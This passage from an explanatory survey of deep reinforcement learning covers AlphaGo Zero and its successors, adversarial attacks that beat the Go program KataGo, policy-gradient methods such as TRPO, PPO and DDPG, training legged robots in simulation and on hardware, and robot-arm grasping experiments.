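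The 100–0 score doesn't measure the effect of removing human data, because the network design also changed. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same training data, a newer type of network raised the rating by over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. For a fairer test, they trained a network of the new design on human games. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its first 24 hours of training.

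At the end of the long training run, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan Hui. With search, its rating was 5,185. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many corner sequences that professionals use and later favored variations that were new to them. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long chases across the board, though people learn them as beginners.

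### An encoded board

AlphaGo received the exact board position from its software as a stack of 19 by 19 grids, each with a 0 or a 1 at every point, so it had no camera or screen images to interpret. People sometimes say that both AlphaGo and DQN learned from raw sensory input, but this is true only of DQN, with the qualifications given earlier.

The first AlphaGo's policy network received each position as 48 grids. Three recorded which points held the player's stones, the opponent's stones or nothing. Most of the others contained facts the software had worked out from the rules, such as how many empty points were next to a group and how many stones a move would capture. Two grids gave the results of a small search for ladders, and another marked moves that were legal and did not fill in the player's own safe spaces. The network predicted human moves with 57.0% accuracy using all the grids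 and 55.7% using only the board and recent moves. The hand-made features therefore improved prediction only slightly, although small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength.

AlphaGo Zero received 17 grids: eight for the current and recent positions of its own stones, eight for the opponent's, and one to show whose turn it was. It had to learn about ladders by itself, which took a long time, but it received a complete and error-free description of the game and a list of legal moves. Its designers also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. A robot with a camera has to work out where things are before it can plan, and AlphaGo Zero's results are not evidence about that task.

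### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Earlier chess programs were superhuman, but their designers had tuned them to chess, and adapting them to another game took a great deal of work. AlphaZero needed little besides the rules. It dropped some of AlphaGo Zero's shortcuts, such as treating rotated boards as equivalent, because pawns would move sideways on a rotated chessboard. It still depended on exact rules to work out the result of each move in its search.

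MuZero removed that dependence by learning its own model of the game, so Bista classes it with model-based methods. It turns what it observes into an internal description and learns to predict how each action would change that description, what reward would follow and who is likely to win. The search uses these predictions, so MuZero could plan in the same way on Atari games, where no one had written out the rules in a form that a search could use. MuZero still has to play the real game to gather experience for learning its model, so it still makes bad moves there during training.

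### Why Go suits free trial and error

The rules of Go are an exact simulator, without the approximations of a simulated robot. Go also needs no separate reset, because every game ends and the next begins on an empty board. AlphaGo Zero stopped any game that reached 722 moves.

Every self-play game has a loser, so the first run produced 4.9 million losses and the second 29 million. None of them damaged anything, and the losing moves were as useful for training as the winning ones. As with Atari, DeepMind had no reason to restrict what the program tried. Earlier Go programs had a rule against filling in their own safe spaces, which is nearly always a blunder, but AlphaGo Zero's designers removed even that rule, so it could make any legal move.

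The two players can also be copies of one program, so training needs no human opponent and can run many games at once. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move. If its games lasted about 150 moves, playing all 4.9 million one after another would have taken more than nine years, so finishing in three days required running about 1,100 at a time. Training a robot this way would require building a thousand robots, and each could still be damaged when it fell.

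The goal was also unusually simple. A player who wins by half a point has fully achieved it, and the game involves no separate harm that the reward could have left out.

### The program that beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs purely to beat it. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of themselves, and their search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not look at its weights.

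The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules KataGo had trained on leave them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. The wins arguably rested on a technicality, and the researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early.

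They then trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time, and the adversary captures all of it at once. The adversary won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won more than 97% of games against the original when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of the games.

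Amateurs can beat the adversary, and its training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's, so Wang and colleagues had not built a stronger Go program. Human experts could learn its strategy and use it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary then stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also built their own defence over nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary again.

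| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

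The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more deeply. But as of mid-2024, none had stopped a newly trained adversary. The separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. They suspect self-play, though they did not test this directly. Two copies of a program have the same weaknesses. If neither has learned to capture a ring, neither will try, even though nothing prevents it, and millions of games can pass without exposing the weakness.

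However, too little experience with rings can't fully explain KataGo's losses. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the training games were against an adversary that used rings, and KataGo learned to beat every adversary it trained against. It still lost to rings of a slightly different shape, which people find no harder to handle than the originals.

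## Walking and running: control of simulated and real legged robots

A legged robot moves by applying a torque, or twisting force, at each of its joints many times a second. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, DeepMind and OpenAI developed ways to train neural networks to choose these torques, and tested their methods on simulated bodies. Other teams later trained networks in simulation and then used them to control real robots, and a few trained robots to walk without a simulator.

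### Why a list of actions is not enough

DQN chooses from a short list of joystick moves by estimating a value for each one. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) considered a similar list for an arm with seven joints. If each joint had only three settings (full torque in either direction, or none), the network would need 3⁷ = 2,187 outputs. With eleven settings per joint, it would need about 19 million. A humanoid with 21 powered joints has about ten billion combinations even at three settings each.

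A list also discards the useful information that torques of 5.0 and 5.1 do nearly the same thing. Without a list, DQN would have to search the whole range of torques at every step for the one with the highest estimated value, which Lillicrap and colleagues judged too slow to be practical.

Policy-based methods avoid both problems. The network typically has one output per joint, which sets the centre of a bell curve. The program draws the joint's torque from that curve. A 21-joint humanoid needs 21 such outputs instead of ten billion. A wider curve makes the agent explore more, because the torques tend to fall farther from the centre.

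### The policy gradient

Training starts with the program running its current policy for a while and recording what happened. It then changes the network's parameters, θ, in the direction

g = E[ Σ Aₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives the action it took at step t. ∇θ log π is the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

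Suppose the network outputs a normal distribution for a knee's torque, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the program samples 2.4. The gradient of log π with respect to the mean is (2.4 − 2.0) / 0.5² = 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, an advantage of +0.5 raises the mean by 0.008 to 2.008, and an advantage of −0.5 lowers it to 1.992. AlphaGo's policy network learned from self-play in much the same way, with the result of the game in place of the advantage.

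The difficulty is in estimating the advantage. A robot may take a thousand actions before it falls, and the total reward reveals little about which of them was at fault. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the rewards with a second network's estimates of state values. Their method, known as GAE, starts from δₜ, the one-step difference in the basic value update, and adds the differences from later steps, with weights that shrink:

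Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the estimate looks. Suppose a robot pushes off too hard and stumbles three steps later, and the four differences are 0.2, 0, 0 and −3. With λ = 0, the push-off gets an advantage of 0.2, so training encourages it. Training discourages it with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96, because the advantage is then 0.2 − 0.86 × 3, or about −2.4.

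An accurate value network would have lowered its estimate as soon as the robot pushed off, and λ = 0 would have worked. A high λ relies less on that network but adds more noise from everything else that happened later. Schulman and colleagues got their best results on a walking biped with λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

### Limiting each update

The gradient gives the direction of a policy update but not its size. The advantages come from the old policy's experience, so they are unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. If the update is too large, the robot may fall over immediately, and the next batch of data will then consist mostly of falls.

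Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, set a limit on how far each update could move the policy. Their method, TRPO, looks for the policy that maximises

E[ (π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) × A ]

while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies at or below a limit δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policies that satisfy the limit form the "trust region". Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their walking experiments. If only the knee in the example above changed, and its curve kept the same width, this limit would let the centre move by about 0.07, or 14% of the standard deviation.

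"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also proves that a method related to TRPO never makes the policy worse. That method subtracts a penalty for changing the policy. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600 times the largest advantage, multiplied by the largest KL divergence in any state, which is so large that the policy could hardly change. TRPO therefore uses a fixed limit on the average divergence instead. The proof no longer strictly applies, but in the experiments the policy usually kept improving.

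TRPO's trust region limits how much a policy can change in each update, but it doesn't restrict the policy's behavior, so a simulated walker can fall thousands of times during training. Achiam and colleagues built Constrained Policy Optimization by adding limits on expected costs to TRPO's update.

TRPO was fairly complicated to program. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced a simpler replacement, PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much. Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 and the new policy makes it 1.5 times as likely. With a clipping limit of 0.2, PPO caps the ratio at 1.2, so the action contributes 2.4 to the objective instead of 3, and raising its probability further adds nothing. If the advantage is −2, PPO doesn't cap the ratio and the action contributes the full −3, so training can still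 make the action less likely.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated tasks, training each version three times per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with a clipping limit of 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, because it scored very low on one task.

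### DDPG: reusing old experience

Lillicrap and colleagues adapted DQN to continuous actions in a method called DDPG. An actor network outputs the torques, and a critic network estimates their value in the current state. If the critic estimates a value of 10.0 for a torque of 2.0 and 10.3 for a torque of 2.1, training raises the actor's output. The actor learns to produce high-value torques directly, so the program never has to search for them.

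DDPG kept DQN's replay memory, and its target networks moved 0.1% of the way toward the trained networks at each step. To explore, it added random noise to the actor's torques. The noise drifted over several steps, because a limb has inertia and rapid, unrelated jolts would mostly cancel out.

DDPG can learn repeatedly from old experience, so it needs less new experience. It solved nearly all of its tasks within 2.5 million steps, about a twentieth of what DQN needed on Atari. Lillicrap and colleagues thought TRPO used experience much less efficiently, and TRPO does collect a new batch for every update.

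### What the simulated walkers learned

The first TRPO experiments used three bodies that could move only within a plane: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The hopper's reward was its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, plus 1 for every time step on which it had not fallen. A fall ended the episode. TRPO learned to move all three bodies forward, while an earlier method with a fixed penalty on policy changes never got the hopper or the walker to make progress.

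One version of TRPO returned the simulated body to a state it had already visited, tried several actions from there, and compared the results, which is normally possible only in a simulator. The other version didn't need to return to earlier states, and Schulman and colleagues noted that it could run on a physical robot. Both versions solved all the walking tasks.

The GAE experiments moved to three dimensions, with a biped with ten powered joints and a quadruped with eight. At each time step, the biped's reward was its forward speed plus 0.2, minus small penalties for effort and hard impacts. Schulman and colleagues added the 0.2 because the biped might otherwise have learned to avoid the penalties by ending each episode as quickly as possible, as on the cliff path with no penalty for falling. After 1,000 updates, the biped had a fast and stable gait. In a separate task, it learned to stand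 up from its back.

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) tested how much a body could learn from a simple reward if its surroundings were varied enough. They trained a planar walker, a quadruped and a 21-joint humanoid on obstacle courses, using a version of PPO that ran on many processors at once. The software generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, platforms or walls. The reward was mainly for moving forward, with no term for jumping or crouching.

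The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. It learned faster when the hurdles grew gradually taller along the course than when tall and short ones were mixed. The walker had to clear a hurdle by chance before it could learn from it, and that almost never happens when every hurdle is tall. DQN had a similar problem on Montezuma's Revenge.

The humanoid's results were less consistent. Heess and colleagues trained several humanoids that ran well on each type of terrain, but other training runs with the same settings produced gaits they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". PPO's inventors trained a different simulated humanoid to run toward a moving target and to get up again while blocks hit it.

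### Joint readings and pixels

Most of these bodies had no camera. The TRPO walker's network received 18 numbers describing the walker's position and velocity. The networks in the obstacle courses received joint angles, joint speeds and similar readings, and the height of the surrounding ground. The flat walker's network received heights at 50 points, from two metres behind the body to eight metres ahead. The simulator supplied these heights directly, but a real robot would have to estimate them from cameras or laser scanners, and the estimates would have errors and blind spots.

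DDPG is the main exception, because Lillicrap and colleagues trained it on every task twice, once from joint readings and once from simulated camera images. The network received 36,864 numbers per step from the images, compared with 41 from the walker's joint readings. The table shows scores for three running or hopping bodies, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a planning program with access to the simulator's exact physics scores 1.

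| Simulated body | Joint readings: average of five runs | Joint readings: best run | Images: average of five runs | Images: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.90 | 1.21 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Walker | 0.71 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 1.48 |

Learning to walk from pixels was possible in 2015, at least for simple simulated bodies viewed by a fixed camera, but it was unreliable. The best hopper trained on images did almost as well as the best one trained on joint readings, but the average hopper trained on images barely beat random actions.

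TRPO could also learn from images, though this was tested on Atari games and not on walking. The version without rewinding outscored the 2013 DQN on four of seven games but scored only 10.8 on Breakout, where DQN scored 168.

### How reliable were the results?

The gap between average and best runs in the DDPG table is typical. A training program sets the network's starting weights and chooses exploratory actions using random numbers, which are all determined by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different policies.

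In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard statistical test comparing the two learning curves gave p = 0.0016, normally strong evidence that they came from different algorithms. The exact p-value deserves little weight, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look striking by luck. The gap still matters because researchers were comparing algorithms using groups no larger than these. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

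Results also depended on which implementation of an algorithm researchers used. Three public implementations of TRPO, using networks of the same size, had average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A researcher could therefore make a new method look better by comparing it with the lowest-scoring implementation.

PPO was very sensitive to the size of its policy network. On the hopper, its average return was 2,790 with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Henderson and colleagues found that updates to the larger network changed the policy about 34 times as much, measured by KL divergence. PPO's clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not rule them out, and it evidently did not prevent them here.

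Nor did any algorithm win everywhere. These are average scores with the default settings:

| Task | DDPG | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker | 1,582 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 214 | 107 |

DDPG has the highest score on HalfCheetah but the lowest on the other three tasks, so ranking the algorithms by HalfCheetah alone would have given the wrong order for the others.

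This weakens claims that one method is better than another, including those in the TRPO, DDPG and PPO papers, which rest on three to five runs per task, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the simulated bodies learned to walk. Better software can make a run repeatable, but results still vary between seeds. In *GzDRL* (2026), five PPO runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced matching learning curves, while five with different seeds produced widely spread ones.

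### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy that walks well in a simulator may fall over on a real robot. The simulated floor may have too much grip, or the robot's true weight may differ slightly from the model's. Motors are a particular problem because a simulated joint can produce exactly the torque the policy commands, while a real motor responds late and imperfectly. Training makes this worse by rewarding any movement that works in the simulator, including one that exploits an error in the physics.

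One remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics during training. Suppose an engineer guesses that a floor's friction coefficient is 0.8, but it is actually 0.6. A policy trained only at 0.8 may slip. If the simulator draws a new value between 0.4 and 1.0 for each episode, the policy has to cope with a range that includes the real floor. However, a gait that works across the whole range may be slower than one suited to the actual floor.

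Heess and colleagues saw a related effect in simulation. Walkers and quadrupeds trained on hurdles sometimes performed better under changes in friction, slope and motor strength than those trained on flat ground, even though neither group had encountered those changes in training.

Another remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019). They recorded how the robot's motors responded to commands and trained a network to predict the resulting torque. They put this network into the simulator in place of an idealised motor, and varied the simulated robot's masses and dimensions. They trained the policies with TRPO and gave them a short history of observations as input. The policies ran on the real robot without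 further training. ANYmal followed speed commands, ran faster than it had with earlier controllers, and got up after falls.

Hwangbo's team used "cost" to mean negative reward, not a separate limit on harm. They trained the robot to maximise the usual discounted sum of rewards, and it learned to recover from falls by falling in simulation.

Later work on ANYmal dealt with rougher ground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Joonho Lee and colleagues first trained a teacher policy that received information available only in simulation, such as the ground's exact shape and friction. They then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher using only the robot's joint and motion sensors, so the student had to infer the terrain from how the legs had recently moved. The student walked on mud, snow and rubble, none of which had appeared in its training. In 2022,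 Takahiro Miki and colleagues added cameras or laser scanners and trained the policy to rely on the joint and motion sensors when the visual or laser data was misleading, as when tall grass looks like solid ground. Their ANYmal completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

Simulation also became much faster. Nikita Rudin and colleagues, in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simulated thousands of ANYmals at once on a single graphics processor and trained them with PPO. Training a policy took under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 for uneven ground.

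Researchers have used the same approach with humanoids. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He and colleagues trained policies in simulation to imitate athletic human movements, then ran them on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They used recordings from the robot to train a network that corrected the simulator's errors, then trained the policies further in the corrected simulator. Simulated practice is also common for robot hands, where contact with objects is harder to model.

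### Learning to walk on the robot itself

A few teams trained robots without a simulator. In 2018 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, entirely in the real world. They used soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, as DDPG does, and also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Minitaur learned to walk in about two hours, over roughly 400 attempts.

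Laura Smith and colleagues cut the time to 20 minutes in *A Walk in the Park* (2022), with a Unitree A1 robot that learned to walk on several indoor and outdoor surfaces. They attributed the speed mostly to careful tuning and implementation of existing methods, details that also had a large effect in Henderson and colleagues' experiments.

*DayDreamer* (2022), by Philipp Wu and colleagues, used a third approach. An A1 robot learned a model of its own movements from real experience and trained its policy on sequences that the model predicted. The robot started on its back and learned within an hour to roll over, stand up and walk. It needed no resets to a standing position, because getting up was part of the task. The researchers then began pushing it, and within about ten minutes it learned to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly.

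### What the simulator bought

Each training run for the GAE biped used 1,000 batches of 50,000 steps. Each step lasted 0.01 seconds, so a run simulated 5.8 days of continuous walking and falling. The computation took about two hours on a 16-core machine, roughly 70 times faster than a real robot could have done the same amount of practice.

An episode ended after 2,000 steps or when the biped's body dropped below 0.8 metres, so a run of 50 million steps contained at least 25,000 episodes. The early episodes would have been short, and if an untrained biped stays up for half a second, the first batch alone contains 1,000 falls. Many of the later episodes would have ended at the time limit, since by then the biped rarely fell.

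On hardware, a person or machine would have had to return the robot to its starting position after each of those 25,000 episodes. At one minute per reset, that would take more than 17 days of nonstop work, on top of the 5.8 days of practice. Schulman and colleagues thought their algorithm could plausibly run on a real robot if there were a way to reset it and "ensure that it doesn't damage itself". Pieter Abbeel, one of the paper's five authors, also worked on Constrained Policy Optimization two years later.

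Minitaur's 400 attempts are about a sixtieth of the biped's minimum, and even if every one had ended in a fall, a person could have picked the robot up each time. The comparison exaggerates the need for a simulator. Four legs are more stable than two, Minitaur is small and light, and soft actor-critic reuses its experience, while TRPO does not. Simulation was useful partly because it let researchers use inefficient algorithms. When practice takes little time or effort, a method that needs 50 million steps but improves steadily may be a better choice than one that needs far fewer.

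For larger robots, the harm each fall can do matters more than the number of falls. A person can pick up a Minitaur, but an adult-sized humanoid that falls can break its own joints or injure someone nearby. Hardly anyone would let such a robot fall even 400 times to learn to walk, so it has to make its early mistakes in simulation.

The simulator also makes it practical to check whether a result was luck by repeating the training with different seeds. Ten runs would take about 20 hours on either Minitaur or one computer simulating the biped. Minitaur would need about 4,000 attempts, with people and spare parts at hand throughout, whereas ten computers could finish the simulated runs in two hours.

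## Robot arms and hands: learning to grasp and manipulate

Physical robot arms are easier to train than physical walking robots. An arm bolted to a table can't fall over, and it can often reset its own task, for example by dropping an object back into the bin it came from. Starting in 2015, researchers at Berkeley and Google had real arms practise on real objects, at first for minutes and later for hundreds of hours. An arm can still hit the table, a person or itself, and the teams handled this risk mostly outside the learning algorithm.

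### From camera image to motor torque

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to hang a coat hanger on a rack, push a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle. Achiam and colleagues later cited this work as one of the field's successes in manipulation.

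The Berkeley team's neural network took in a colour image of 240 by 240 pixels twenty times a second, together with the arm's joint angles, gripper position and velocities, and output a torque for each of the arm's seven joints. The team trained vision and movement together so that the vision layers could learn to extract the information needed to move the arm. Usually, one program finds the object and another moves the arm.

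Training a network of 92,000 parameters directly by trial and error would have needed far too much practice on a real robot. The team used guided policy search instead, in which simple controllers learn by trial and error and the network learns to imitate them. Each controller handles one starting situation, such as one position of the bottle, and sets the torques by a linear formula:

u = Kx + k + noise

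Here u stands for the torques, and x is the full state, including the exact position of the bottle. K and k are numbers that training adjusts separately for each moment of the movement. Suppose that, for one joint, K is −2, k is 0.5 and x measures how far the gripper is from its intended path. When the gripper is on the path, x is 0 and the average torque is 0.5. If the gripper drifts by 0.3, the average torque becomes −2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.1, which pushes it back.

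The robot runs each controller in five-second attempts. The software uses the recordings to fit a linear model that predicts the next state from the current state and torques, then uses the model to calculate a better controller. The model is accurate only near the recorded movements, so the software limits the KL divergence between the old controller's movements and the new one's, much as TRPO limits its policy updates. The network then learns, through supervised training, to produce the controllers' torques from the camera image and joint readings, without being given the bottle's position.

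A controller that has the exact position could settle on movements that the network can't reproduce from an image. Guided policy search therefore treats the two as one problem:

minimise E[cost of the controllers' movements], subject to p(u | x) = π(u | x)

The controllers' distribution over torques, p, must match the network's, π. The software enforces this gradually by penalising both the controllers and the network for differences between p and π, so the controllers also move towards what the network can do. Two to four rounds were enough for each task.

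| Task | Attempts in training | Success, trained positions | Success, new positions | Success, distracting objects in view | New positions, vision trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 156 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 171 | 96.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Toy hammer | 240 | 91.1% | 86.7% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| Bottle cap | 288 | 88.9% | 83.3% | 62.5% | 58.3% |

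The last column shows results for a network whose vision layers learned only to locate the object. Joint training did better on every task, though some of the tests were small. With the bottle at new positions, for example, joint training succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts and the other network in 7 of 12. The other network's vision layers were probably too imprecise, because a network trained to locate the cube was off by about a centimetre, and many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres.

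Each policy took three to four hours to train, including only about 15 minutes of robot trials. The method reduced the practice needed by training with information that was unavailable to the finished policy, which ran on camera images and joint readings. During training, the PR2 usually held the target object in its left gripper, so the software could calculate the object's position from the arm's joints. The vision layers were also pretrained on about 1,000 images labelled with that position, and their first-layer filters came from a network trained to classify photographs.

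Guided policy search also had a safety advantage. During training, only the simple controllers moved the robot, never the partly trained network, which can output almost any torque. Levine and colleagues initialized each controller to hold the arm near its starting position, with smaller random torques at joints that had more mass to move. Their main stated purpose was "to avoid dangerous actions during the first iteration". The cost function had terms for distance from the target, torque size and, for the bottle cap, wrist speed, but none for collisions.

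### Rooms full of arms

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Google in which between six and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts in two months to pick household and office objects out of bins. People turned the system on and changed the objects, and the arms labelled their own results. After each attempt, the arm checked whether its fingers had closed completely, then dropped whatever it held and compared pictures of the bin from before and after the drop.

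The network took in the current camera image, an earlier image without the gripper, and a proposed movement, and estimated the probability that the movement would end in a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the software sampled 64 candidates, kept the best six, drew 64 more from a bell curve fitted to those six, and did this for three rounds. It repeated the procedure two to five times a second, so the arm could follow an object that rolled away.

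Two rules controlled when the gripper closed and when the arm lifted it. The gripper closed if the estimated chance of success from closing immediately was more than 90% of the estimate for the best movement. If it was 50% or less of that estimate, the arm lifted the gripper before moving, partly to avoid hitting other objects. For example, if the estimate for the best movement was 0.80, the gripper would close if the estimate for closing immediately was 0.75, and the arm would lift it if that estimate was 0.30.

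The trained system failed on 20% of its attempts to grasp unfamiliar objects. A hand-designed system with a depth camera failed on 35%, and a version that looked once and then moved without further feedback failed on 43%. More training data greatly reduced failures. When the arms had to empty a bin without putting objects back, the failure rate over 30 grasps was 47.5% with roughly the first eighth of the data, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it.

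Whether this counts as reinforcement learning is debatable. The network learned to predict success or failure, which is supervised learning, but the arms used its predictions to collect the next batch of data, and the team retrained it four times during data collection. Levine and colleagues show that the procedure matches a form of Q-learning when each grasp involves only one decision. With more decisions, it relies on the approximation that moving from A to B to C has the same effect as moving straight from A to C, which fails if the gripper knocks something over at B.

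About half of the attempts used random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. That implies 280,000 to 360,000 failed grasps in the random half alone. The arms could withstand so many failures because a failed grasp usually meant closing on nothing or dropping a stapler a short distance. The arms were light, the grippers gave way under pressure, and the metal bins had sloping sides to keep objects from getting stuck in the corners. The software could also discard candidate movements that went outside the workspace or past a joint's limits. The visible damage was to the gripper fingers, which wore down unevenly over the months. This was useful because the network had to learn to grasp with fingers of slightly different shapes.

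### Opening a door within set limits

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to teach two robot arms to pull open a door. The network received 21 numbers from an arm's joints and gripper and from a sensor attached to the door, but no camera images.

Their method, NAF, handles continuous actions by giving the value estimate a fixed shape:

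Q(x, u) = V(x) − ½ (u − μ)ᵀ P (u − μ)

For each state, the network outputs the state's value V, the best action μ, and P, which sets how quickly an action's value falls as the action moves away from μ. For one joint with μ = 2.0 and P = 4, an action of 2.5 is worth ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 less than the best action. The program can get the best action directly from the formula, whereas DDPG needs a second network to find it.

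Both arms sent their experience to one central computer, which trained continuously and sent updated policies back. Training took about 2.5 hours with two arms and well over four with one. The final two-arm policy opened the door in 20 out of 20 attempts, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The door stayed in one place throughout, and the reward guided the arm by scoring its distance from the handle and how far the door had opened.

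Gu and colleagues wrote that safe exploration "poses a significant challenge" for training on real robots, and they built limits into every experiment. The software limited each joint's speed and range of motion, and kept the gripper inside an imaginary sphere. If a command would have taken the gripper outside the sphere, the software redirected the movement along the sphere's surface and added a small push towards the centre. These limits were enough when the arm touched nothing, but tasks with contact needed additional rules.

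In a simpler task, where the arm had to reach a point in space, the limits on speed and joint range, together with more distant targets, made the real arms less accurate than the simulated ones. The team counted a real reach as successful if it came within 10 centimetres of the target, compared with 5 in simulation.

### QT-Opt: 580,000 grasps

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) returned to grasping in *QT-Opt*, using seven arms at Google and a long-term objective. The earlier grasping network scored a movement by whether a grasp at the end of it would succeed. QT-Opt estimates the value of each small movement given what the arm could do afterwards, so a movement that only prepares for a grasp can score well. It chooses actions by the same sample-and-refine search as the earlier system, without an actor network.

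The arms made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot-hours over four months. A network trained only on those recordings grasped unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. After about 28,000 more attempts with the latest policy, the rate rose to 96%, compared with 78% for the 2016 method. The 96% figure comes from a test of 714 attempts with 28 recorded failures, three of which were successful grasps that the automatic check missed.

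The arm also showed some new behaviour, knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up and breaking up a block puzzle that was too wide for the gripper. When the researchers pushed a tennis ball away just as the gripper closed, QT-Opt still got the ball on 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the earlier method.

The input was mostly raw pixels. In one comparison on the recorded data, the success rate was 53% with the image alone and 70% when the network also received the gripper's height and whether it was open.

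Random actions at the start would have produced too few successes to learn from, so Kalashnikov and colleagues began with a scripted routine. It picked a random spot above the bin, lowered the open gripper, closed it and lifted, which worked 15% to 30% of the time. Once the learned policy reached 50%, it took over, with 20% of its actions random. The random part mattered. In a simulated test, the team trained networks on equal amounts of data from different sources:

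| Source of 300,000 recorded steps | Grasp success after training |
|---|---|
| Scripted routine only | 20% |
| Half-trained QT-Opt policy only | 37% |
| Half from each | 86% |

Both sources grasped successfully about 30% of the time, so the difference was in the variety of their actions. The scripted routine nearly always moved down and then up, and its recordings contained little about what happens when the robot moves differently. This is direct evidence that a robot can learn more from a mixture that includes many poor actions than from sensible actions alone, and it is one reason researchers are reluctant to restrict exploration.

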